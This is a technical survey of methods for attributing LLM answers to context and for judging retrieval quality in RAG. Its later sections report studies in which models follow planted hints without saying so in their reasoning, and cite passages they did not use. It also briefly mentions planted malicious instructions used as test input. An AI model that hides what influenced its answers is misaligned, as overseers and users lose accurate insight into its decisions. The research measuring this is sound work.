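ContextCite removes many sources at once and works out afterwards which of them mattered. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random *mask* $m$, a list of ones and zeros that keeps each source with probability one half.
3. Calculate $f(m)$, the probability of the original response when the context holds only the sources that the mask keeps.
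4. Convert it to a *logit*, $\log\frac{f(m)}{1-f(m)}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.
5. After 32 or more masks, fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The fit in the last step minimises

$$\sum_{j}\left(\text{logit} f(m_j) - b - \sum_{i} w_i m_{ji}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

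where $w_i$ is the score of source $i$ and $b$ is a constant. The last term, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. It lets the method work with fewer masks than sources, provided that only a few sources matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually so. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

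The two sentences in that example had nearly independent effects, but the effect of each policy document depends on whether the other is present. The logit of 0.1 is −2.2 and the logit of 0.9 is +2.2. If the developer runs all four combinations and ignores the penalty, the linear fit gives each document a weight of 2.2 both when either document is enough and when both are needed. Like the Shapley value, ContextCite therefore can't distinguish these two cases, because a linear model has no term for two sources acting together.

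Some of its successors add such terms. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also starts from random masks, but it fits decision trees, which can represent combinations, and then extracts the most important combinations. On average over four datasets, it predicted the effects of new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit. One of the datasets used Llama-3.1-8B on questions that need several Wikipedia articles. The method is practical because large interactions usually contain smaller ones. If three sentences matter jointly, some pair of them usually matters too. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), picked out the three sentences that people had marked as jointly necessary in a context of 128 sentences, but it needs about ten times as many model runs as *ProxySPEX*.

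### How researchers test an attribution

Researchers don't know how much each sentence truly contributed to a response, so they check whether the scores predict the results of further ablations. The *top-k log-probability drop* is how much the log-probability of the response falls when they remove the $k$ highest-scoring sources. A larger drop means that the method found sources that matter more to the response. With the two duplicate policies, removing only the top source gives a drop of 0, so testing only at $k = 1$ would wrongly suggest that even a sensible attribution had found nothing important. Removing the top two gives a drop of $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

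The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores together. The researcher draws new random masks, adds up the scores of the sources each mask keeps, and ranks the masks by that sum. The LDS is the rank correlation between this predicted order and the order of the actual probabilities, so an LDS of 1 means the scores put every mask in the right order.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about one Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that need several) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three baselines that need less computation. In a separate experiment, they planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A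 planted command is easy to find because it is a single strong cause with no duplicate.

### Cheaper approximations

Even 32 extra passes per answer is a lot for a product that handles many requests. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out with three shortcuts. It stores and reuses the model's intermediate results for the text before each deleted source, since the deletion doesn't change them, which makes the calculation about 1.6 times as fast. It removes whole paragraphs first and tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It also uses a small model in place of a large one. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combinations of these shortcuts ran more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out.

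The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The correlation between the two was 0.97 over all the HotpotQA paragraphs, so the assumption usually holds. But two paragraphs that both state the 60-day rule would each score zero, and the method could discard both before testing any of their sentences.

*ARC-JSD*, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Attributing Response to Context*, also removes one sentence at a time, but it measures the change with JSD. For each token $r_j$ of the response, it compares the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens with and without the sentence $c_i$, and adds up the results:

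$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \text{JSD}\big(P(r_j \mid C, Q),\; P(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i, Q)\big)$$

The sentence with the highest total becomes the attribution. In tests with four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, this sentence matched the human annotators' choice about 10.7% more often, on average, than the sentences chosen by ContextCite and other baselines. Li and colleagues report speedups of up to three times over those baselines, but ARC-JSD needs as many passes as leave-one-out, so ContextCite with 32 masks takes less compute on the MuSiQue dataset, where the average context has 94 sentences. Agreement with annotators is also a doubtful measure of influence, because they marked the sentence that supports the right answer, and the model may have relied on a different one. Since JSD has no sign, a sentence that made the response less likely can also score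 as high as one that made it more likely.

Other methods use the model's internal values instead of ablation. The model already computes *attention weights*, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token when computing the next one. A *gradient* score measures how much the response's probability would change if a token's internal representation changed slightly, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Both are unreliable when used directly. For example, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

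A model has hundreds of *attention heads*, components that each compute their own weights, and only some of them track the information that the model uses. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore learn a coefficient for each head. They run 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples and fit the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicts the ablations' effects. Their method, AT2, then attributes a new answer in less than half the time of a forward pass, about as well as a fit with many ablations. Training takes about 64,000 passes, so AT2 uses less computation than a method that runs 32 passes per answer only after roughly 2,000 answers. The developer must also repeat the training for each model and needs access to the model's internals.

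In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present a method with a guarantee on the error, which the other fast methods lack. Instead of deleting tokens, they give each one a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and write the model's output as a Taylor series in these variables. Backpropagation gives the linear term for every token at once. To estimate the higher terms, they differentiate those gradients again along random directions and combine the results. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method of this general type can use fewer evaluations. The guarantee requires *stability*, meaning that the higher terms of the series shrink quickly enough.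 Liaw and colleagues found shrinkage consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but it is not yet known whether it holds in large ones.

For a context of 100 sentences, the costs compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Cost per answer | What it misses or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 forward passes | Gives duplicates zero |
| AttriBoT | As little as 1/300 of leave-one-out's time | Gives duplicates zero |
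| ARC-JSD | 101 forward passes | No sign; gives duplicates close to zero |
| Exact Shapley | $2^{100}$ subsets | Hides the type of interaction |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes | Hides the type of interaction |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 forward passes | Measures interactions, at a high price |
| AT2 | Under half a forward pass | 64,000 training passes per model |

In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) also make ContextCite more efficient. They choose each new mask based on the results so far, which reduces the number of model queries by up to 30%. AT2 is probably the strongest of these successors for routine use on an open model, but ProxySPEX is more informative when a developer needs to understand one important decision.

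### When the model already knows the answer

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite and AttriBoT with two other methods. TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search designed for long contexts, and TokenShapley applies a Shapley-style calculation to single tokens. In addition to the usual tests, they used a measure based on correct answers. It combines the share of the context's accuracy gain that the top-ranked segments recover by themselves with the share that disappears when the researchers remove them. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

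| Method | Top-1 log-probability drop (HotpotQA) | LDS (HotpotQA) | Accuracy-based score, top 3 (security questions) | Agreement of rankings before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 26.5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 27.0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 25.8 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

TokenShapley does far worse than the other methods on the usual tests, but it beats ContextCite on the accuracy-based score. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual tests favour methods that resemble them, since leave-one-out nearly optimises the top-1 drop and ContextCite fits almost exactly what the LDS measures. The accuracy results also show the effect of overlap between segments. TracLLM's top three segments alone recovered the whole accuracy gain, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it because the remaining segments could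 partly replace them.

The last column comes from an experiment on parametric knowledge. The researchers built 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with six relevant segments of context. They trained the models further on the documents behind three of the segments, then recomputed the attributions. Agreement between the rankings before and after this training was between 0.34 and 0.56 across the three models, where 1 would mean the rankings stayed the same. The scores of the methods that rely on the response's probability also fell. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the scores to tell which segments the model had already learned, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

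Trinh and colleagues think an attribution method is at fault if it gives a low score to a segment that supports the answer just because the model already knows the segment's content. If attribution is supposed to measure causal influence, however, the low score is correct, because the model would have given the same answer without the segment. Still, a developer who takes a low score to mean "irrelevant" might delete the page that a customer needs to check the answer.

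A model may have used a passage even when the passage's score is low. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If they are right, models often take from the context an answer they could also have recalled, and deleting the passage then doesn't change the answer. The classifiers did worse when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, so they may partly be detecting matching text.

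### A fixed response and a different decision

Nearly all of these methods hold the response fixed and explain why the model gave that particular text a high probability. But a developer usually wants to know whether the agent would have decided differently. If the agent copies a phrase from a policy page, removing the page makes the exact wording far less probable, but the agent might still approve the refund in other words. A drop of 26 in the natural logarithm of the response's probability means that the response has become about 200 billion times less likely, but it does not show what the model would have written instead.

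The opposite error occurs in long answers. Suppose the agent writes, "These headphones failed within our 60-day limit, so I have approved your refund." To attribute only the words after "so", ContextCite keeps the first half of the sentence fixed while it removes sources. Because that half already states that the headphones failed within the limit, approval is likely even without the policy passage, so the passage seems to have had no influence on the decision. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by linking each generated token to the prompt and to the model's earlier tokens, then following influence along the paths between them. This captures the passage's indirect influence through the first half of the sentence, though the method still explains only the text that the model wrote.

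To learn about the decision, the developer can delete the source and let the model write a new answer, ideally several times, with the controls for random variation that any ablation needs. *ProvenAI* (2026) takes this approach and separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents match the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. For a yes-or-no decision, it takes less compute to apply an attribution method to the difference between the log-probabilities of "approve" and "refuse", instead of the probability of one long reply. The developer can then use attribution to narrow forty sentences down to three or four, and test those by generating new answers.

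### The model's own citations

Many products already show citations, which could substitute for attribution with no extra work if they were reliable. Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations reflect real influence in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence for the answer, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words.

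The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen that document at random. The figure rose to 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and to 55% for documents that it had cited for other statements. The paper's headline figure, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, therefore measures how often the model cited one kind of planted text, not how often its citations are unfaithful in normal use. The test also does not show that the answers came from memory, because the model may have read the answer in a genuine document and then cited the altered one as well.

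*Cited but Unused* tests the source of the answer more directly. The researchers find a fact, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, change it throughout the passages, and ask the model again. A model that gives the changed fact used the context, while one that repeats the original relied on its memory. On 800 questions per model, the share of answers from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), 13.3% for the largest (14 billion) and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the context, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in identifying where a claim had come from.

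The percentages depend heavily on the edit. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. An early version of the experiment left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The method also makes the passage contradict the model's memory, then records which one the answer follows. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, so the share of answers that the model would have given from memory anyway could be much higher.

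A model can cite a passage it did not use. *Cited but Unused* describes a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of one 8-billion-parameter model. They found that the model chose its citations by shallow rules, in a process that ran alongside the one that produced the answer.

### What groundedness can establish

Developers usually check citations with a groundedness score, often from a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another. *Cited but Unused* tested whether an NLI model could tell which claims came from memory and which came from the context. On all six models, its results were indistinguishable from guessing.

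The paper attributes the result to the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well but not this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so no citation could agree with a claim from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed date for none of the 35 cited claims from memory and for 96.5% of those from the context. A plain text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the NLI model gave the unsupported claims a higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21). The experiment therefore shows that this checker was bad at detecting wrong dates, which it was meant to do.

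The Berlin example shows that the structural objection doesn't depend on an experiment. When the page and the model's memory agree, even a perfect checker will find that the page fully supports the answer, whether the model used the page or its memory.

A reliable groundedness score can still show whether the cited page contains the claim and whether the model invented details, but it covers only what the answer states. If the agent approves a refund for the water-damaged headphones and writes that the shop refunds goods that fail within 60 days, the policy page supports the statement, but the agent has overlooked the exception in the same sentence of the policy.

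The score is more informative when combined with attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sources behind each of Llama-3-8B's answers, then asked the same model whether those sources alone supported the answer. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this detected the model's errors much better than having it check its answers against the whole context. If the sources behind a statement don't support it, the statement is probably a misreading.

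*Cited but Unused* compared ten signals for detecting answers from memory without editing any passages. The best ones compared the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the context, and scored 0.79 on average, where 0.5 is guessing. This is not good enough to act on when such claims are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the rest. It would flag 64 claims correctly and 184 wrongly. These signals also measure whether the model has memorized a fact, but a model can still take a memorized date from the passage.

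### The model's stated reasons

The other substitute that needs no extra computation is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Researchers test it by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint in the prompt that points to one of the options. They select the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could sway models whose explanations never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues extended it in 2025 to six kinds of hint and to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

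Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, in 41,832 runs on 498 questions. The rate of admission ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the type of training predicted it better than model size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models admitted following a user's suggested answer in only 53.9% of cases. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a rate measured with one kind of hint may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

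These rates are rough. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 answers by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case reasoning that leaves out the hint could be accurate. The design also counts only cases in which the hint worked, so a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it mattered, would score 100%. Zhou and colleagues, who also penalised false admissions, found that leading models scored much closer to chance.

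A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a customer who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

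The problem also occurs with ordinary questions that contain no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' responses to such questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but still produced such inconsistencies.

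Young summarises an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being a complete record of what the model computed. That seems right when the model states what influenced it. If the shop's agent writes that it approved a refund because of an old note about electronics, the developer knows which memory to delete in the next ablation. If the agent's reasoning never mentions the note, the developer learns much less, because Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning left out the hint in most cases where the hint had changed the answer.

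## How well retrieval scores predict answer accuracy

Ablation and attribution need extra model runs for every answer, so it would be useful to know when a retrieval score can replace them. Most of the evidence comes from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search program supplies. Researchers vary the retrieved documents, score each set, have the model answer from it, grade the answer, and then calculate how strongly the scores correlate with the grades.

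The correlation between retrieval scores and answer accuracy depends on whether you compare different document sets for one question, different questions, or whole retrieval systems averaged over many questions. Suppose that finding the right policy page raises the refund agent's chance of a correct decision from 0.60 to 0.70, and that the retriever finds it for half the questions. Across questions, the correlation between finding the page and deciding correctly is about 0.1. But if the shop compares many retrievers that differ only in how often they find the page, the correlation between average retrieval score and average decision accuracy approaches 1 as the number of test questions grows.

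When a comparison covers different questions, their difficulty also matters, because an easy question may produce both a high retrieval score and a correct answer. Varying the document sets at random for a single question holds difficulty constant, so any systematic difference in accuracy comes from the documents.

### eRAG: labelling documents by the answers they produce

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed letting the model's own performance decide which documents are relevant. Their method, eRAG, gives the model one retrieved document at a time and grades each answer. For a question $q$ with the reference answer $y$, the label of document $d$ is

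$$G_q[d] = E\big(M(q, \{d\}),\, y\big)$$

where $M$ is the model and $E$ is the grade, for example 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The developer then calculates precision, nDCG or another standard score from these labels instead of human ones.

Salemi and Zamani tested eRAG on three question-answering datasets, one fact-checking dataset and one set of conversations. The model was T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters. They trained it for these tasks and gave it 50 documents per question. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are the best results for each kind of label on Natural Questions, with documents from BM25, a long-established retriever that matches words:

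| Source of the relevance labels | Highest Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Another model (Mistral-7B) judges each document | 0.06 |
| The benchmark's record of which pages support the answer | 0.22 |
| The document contains the reference answer | 0.36 |
| eRAG | 0.53 |

eRAG's reported gains over the other labels ranged from 0.168 to 0.494 across the datasets. But the benchmark's labels were crude, because they counted every 100-word passage from a supporting Wikipedia page as relevant. eRAG was also about 2.5 times as fast as running the model on all 50 documents together.

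Since eRAG tests each document alone, it misses documents that are useful only in combination. Its correlation with the final answers fell as the number of documents grew. The correlation was also somewhat lower when the model read all the documents in one prompt, as current models usually do, than when it first processed each one separately.

### UDCG: counting the harm from distractors

Trappolini and colleagues wanted a score that also reflects the harm a passage can do. They told each model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the documents didn't contain the answer. They then measured each irrelevant passage's *distracting effect*, the probability that the model answers anyway when it sees only that passage. They gave six models one relevant passage and four distractors, either all weak (a distracting effect below 0.2) or all strong (above 0.8). Both kinds of context get the same standard retrieval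 scores, but accuracy on Natural Questions was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the strong distractors.

To capture this difference, they define the utility of passage $p$ for question $q$ as

$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\big(1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)\big)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one. A relevant passage scores close to 1 if the model readily answers from it, and a strong distractor scores close to −1. This is narrower than utility in the sense of how much a passage improves the result, because it comes from testing the passage alone.

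Their Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG) combines the passages in a context:

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma(\bar{u}_{\text{rel}} + \gamma\, \bar{u}_{\text{dis}})$$

Here $\bar{u}_{\text{rel}}$ is the sum of the relevant passages' utilities divided by the total number of passages, $\bar{u}_{\text{dis}}$ is the same calculation for the irrelevant passages (distractors), and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weight $\gamma$ is 1/3, so a distractor counts a third as much as a relevant passage. For a relevant passage with utility 0.9 and four weak distractors at −0.1, UDCG is 0.54. With four strong distractors at −0.9, it falls to 0.49.

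To test the score, they built ten contexts per question, each with five passages drawn at random from the top 25 search results. Half the contexts contained at least one relevant passage. They ranked the ten contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. They then used Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks, to compare this ranking with the one from each retrieval score.

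They did this for six models and five datasets, one of them biomedical. The correlation ran from 0.236 to 0.752 for nDCG and from 0.397 to 0.803 for UDCG. These are the averages over the five datasets, alongside the results of the distractor test:

| Model | Accuracy, weak distractors | Accuracy, strong distractors | Mean correlation, nDCG | Mean correlation, UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
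| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The paper describes the improvement over nDCG as 36%, but over all 30 combinations of model and dataset the average rises from about 0.54 to 0.64, which is 18%. Plain precision beat nDCG in all 30 combinations, and UDCG beat precision in all 30. The results on Natural Questions, averaged over the six models, show where the gain comes from:

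| Score | What changes from the row above | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG | – | 0.52 |
| Precision | Position no longer matters | 0.55 |
| UDCG without distractors | Relevant passages count by how readily the model answers from them | 0.58 |
| Full UDCG | Distractors count against the context | 0.61 |

The three changes contribute about equally to the gain, so counting distractors accounts for only about a third of it. A version of UDCG with a separate learned weight for each position did hardly any better than the simple one. In controlled tests, accuracy fell when the only relevant passage was in the middle, but position apparently had little effect in these more varied contexts.

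Trappolini and colleagues also simulated a perfect retriever that ranks passages by relevance alone, by choosing the best five of 25 passages according to their relevance labels. The models still gave wrong answers to 9% to 18% of questions. Choosing passages by utility instead reduced this to 3% to 11%, mostly because the models abstained more often. The share of correct answers rose by less than two percentage points.

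### How the definition of a correct answer affects the correlation

In the UDCG experiments, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference and the context contains a relevant passage. Suppose a model answers a question in ten contexts, five of which contain a relevant passage, but ignores them all and each time gives the same answer from memory, which matches the reference. Only the five answers given with a relevant passage count as correct, so the presence of a relevant passage correlates perfectly with measured accuracy even though no passage influenced the answers.

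The rule makes sense for a hospital or a refund department, which may want an assistant that abstains when the documents don't contain the answer, even if it could guess correctly. The instruction to abstain should also make answers from memory less common. But the correlations show how well retrieval scores predict *correct answers that the context supports*, and they are probably higher than correlations with plain accuracy would be. This affects the comparison between UDCG and nDCG less, because both use the same relevance labels.

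It is a bigger problem for eRAG, which doesn't use those labels. In these experiments, eRAG's correlations were between 0.31 and 0.41 on Natural Questions but close to zero on two other datasets, with a low of −0.13. Trappolini and colleagues give two reasons. eRAG ignores the harm from distractors, and they graded its single-document answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and is a poor guide to correctness. Salemi and Zamani had used exact matches for their question-answering datasets.

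The treatment of abstentions probably made this worse. Suppose the correct answer is "August 1998". eRAG gives a passage some credit if it leads the model to answer "July 1998", because one word matches, but no credit if it leads the model to abstain. The experiment ranks wrong answers below abstentions, so eRAG can put the contexts without a relevant passage in the wrong order. eRAG can also give an irrelevant passage a high label if the model answers correctly from memory. Consistent with this, only 71% to 77% of the contexts chosen by eRAG contained a relevant passage, although one was available for 87% of the questions.

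The two papers also differ in whether they compare results across questions or within one. Salemi and Zamani correlated scores across questions, and an easy question can raise both eRAG's label and the final grade. In their fact-checking task, for example, a model that judges a claim to be true whatever it reads will give the same verdict with each document alone as with all 50. If that verdict is right, the eRAG score and the final grade are both perfect, even though the documents had no effect on the verdict. Trappolini and colleagues compared contexts for the same question, which removes this source of correlation.

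Finally, the papers used different models. Salemi and Zamani used a small model trained to process documents separately, which suits eRAG, while Trappolini and colleagues used general-purpose models that read five passages together. These differences may not explain much, though. In Salemi and Zamani's tests, eRAG's correlation changed little with a model almost four times as large or with a single prompt for all the documents, and eRAG did better with fewer documents. Both of their models were very small by current standards, so this isn't conclusive, but how the papers grade answers and which contexts they compare may explain more of the conflict between their results. Neither paper varies those two factors separately. The most informative test would be to run eRAG on the ten-context design with exact-match labels and count answers from memory as correct. If its correlation stayed near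 zero, its earlier success would probably have come from differences between questions.

### Coverage and long reports

The most favourable evidence concerns long answers that combine many facts. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested 15 retrieval systems on two text benchmarks. One requires reports on 19 complex topics, drawn from news in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and the other has 55 shorter questions. Each topic has a list of *nuggets*, single facts that a complete answer should include. They scored each generated report by the share of nuggets it covered with a citation to a document containing them.

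They compared ordinary nDCG, based on relevance, with scores for how many nuggets the documents cover. The main one was α-nDCG, which gives less credit for a nugget that a higher-ranked document already contains. Four pipelines then wrote reports from the documents. The simplest one searches once, two others first write additional queries, and the last one searches repeatedly to fill gaps in what it has found. These are the correlations with nugget coverage on the complex topics:

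| Pipeline | α-nDCG, by topic | Relevance nDCG, by topic | α-nDCG, by system | Relevance nDCG, by system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Repeated searches | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Coverage clearly predicts better than relevance for individual topics. A retriever that returns 20 relevant articles about the same event scores well on relevance but misses most of the information the report needs. When comparing whole systems with the one-search pipeline, though, relevance predicted as well as coverage, perhaps because retrievers that are good at finding relevant documents also tend to find varied ones. On the benchmark with shorter questions, where one good document is often enough, relevance was nearly as good as coverage for individual topics too (0.35 against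 0.44 with one search).

The correlations by system were weaker for the pipelines that write their own queries, and weakest, at 0.29, for the one that searches repeatedly. That pipeline can partly make up for a poor first search, and its best result came from a system built on BM25, the weakest retriever. But its reports were no better overall, with average coverage of 0.54 against 0.56 for a single search. With only 15 systems, the correlation of 0.29 is very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

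The correlation of 0.81 depends on including some poor retrievers. Recalculating from the published scores without the four systems that had the lowest α-nDCG gives a correlation of −0.14 among the other eleven. With ordinary nDCG on the nugget labels, it is about 0.25. Eleven systems are too few to rule out a relationship, but a developer choosing between two good modern retrievers can't rely on the 0.81. The scores are much better at identifying a retriever that is clearly worse than the rest.

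Like the rule in the UDCG experiments, the citation requirement may raise the correlation, because a report earns credit only for facts it can cite from the documents. Samuel and colleagues repeated the analysis on the complex topics with a second evaluator that doesn't require citations for this measure. For the one-search pipeline, the correlation with α-nDCG fell from 0.81 to 0.68, which is still substantial. The two evaluators differ in other ways too, so the citation rule may not explain the whole drop.

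In an experiment with articles written from videos, better retrieval was associated with more factually accurate articles (correlations of about 0.65) but lower coverage (−0.54 to −0.68). The articles were about major events from 2015 to 2023, and Samuel and colleagues think the model mostly wrote from parametric knowledge and used the videos to check it. Coverage varied only from 86.6% to 90.9% across the ten systems, so the negative correlations reflect small differences. Still, a retrieval score can't predict coverage well if the model can write most of the article without the retrieved material.

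### How many documents to retrieve

Recall requires knowing how many relevant documents exist, which a developer with a large and changing collection usually doesn't. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, tested whether this matters for predicting answer quality. Let $K$ be the number of retrieved documents, $n_p$ the number of relevant ones among them, and $N_p$ the number of relevant ones in the whole collection. The standard F measure, which combines precision and recall, is

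$$F = \frac{n_p}{\alpha K + (1-\alpha) N_p}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on precision. They compared it with nDCG and with a simple measure of their own that doesn't use $N_p$:

$$T = (1-\alpha)\, n_p - \alpha\, \frac{K - n_p}{K}$$

$T$ adds credit for each relevant document and subtracts a penalty for the share of irrelevant ones. If two of the shop's five retrieved passages are relevant and $\alpha = 0.5$, then $T = 1 - 0.3 = 0.7$.

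The researchers used about 6,100 queries from four sources, and each query had 2 to 15 relevant documents. For each query, GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer from the top $K$ documents and another from all the relevant documents, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely the first answer matched the second. Retrieval scores correlated moderately with these ratings. $T$ usually predicted the ratings about as well as $F$ or better, so knowing the total number of relevant documents added little.

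The best measure depended more on the type of document and the ratio of $K$ to $N_p$ than on which of four small retrieval models the researchers used. For abstracts of scientific papers, answers were best when $K$ was close to $N_p$. Retrieving fewer documents left out information, and retrieving many more added irrelevant abstracts that seemed to confuse the model. When $K$ was much larger than $N_p$, nDCG predicted the ratings best, perhaps because the order of the documents matters more when most of them are irrelevant. For short, simple texts, retrieving more documents usually kept improving the answers.

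This is consistent with the UDCG result that order matters little, because those contexts had only five passages. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to nDCG, which has no setting to adjust, while for F and $T$ the researchers report the highest correlation over different values of $\alpha$. The same model also wrote and rated the answers, using an answer based only on relevant documents as the standard. The ratings therefore measure how much of the relevant information an answer contains, which is closer to coverage than to accuracy.

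### Conditions for a predictive score

The score should measure the text the model reads. Many systems shorten retrieved documents before passing them on, and Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, tested an extreme case in which the model received only 160 tokens of evidence. On HotpotQA, answer quality had a correlation of 0.31 with recall of the top five documents and 0.50 with whether the correct answer still appeared in the shortened text. Even when the search had found every necessary document, the answer did not appear in the shortened text in 27% of cases, including a few where the text worded it differently. Most products give their models far more than 160 tokens, so they should lose less when they shorten documents, but developers can easily run the same check.

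The task determines which score to use. Precision can suit short factual questions, while reports on complex topics need a measure of coverage. Some differences in retrieval scores hardly matter for any of these tasks. In *ANN Search* (2026), recall means the share of the mathematically closest documents that a fast, approximate search finds. Reducing recall from 1.0 to 0.4 changed answer quality only slightly on three question-answering benchmarks, because the search replaced the missing documents with others nearly as close to the query.

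Averages over many questions are more predictable than single answers. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25 with newer retrievers and tracked the results for each question. On Natural Questions, one replacement raised the number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959, but 63 questions that had one under BM25 no longer did.

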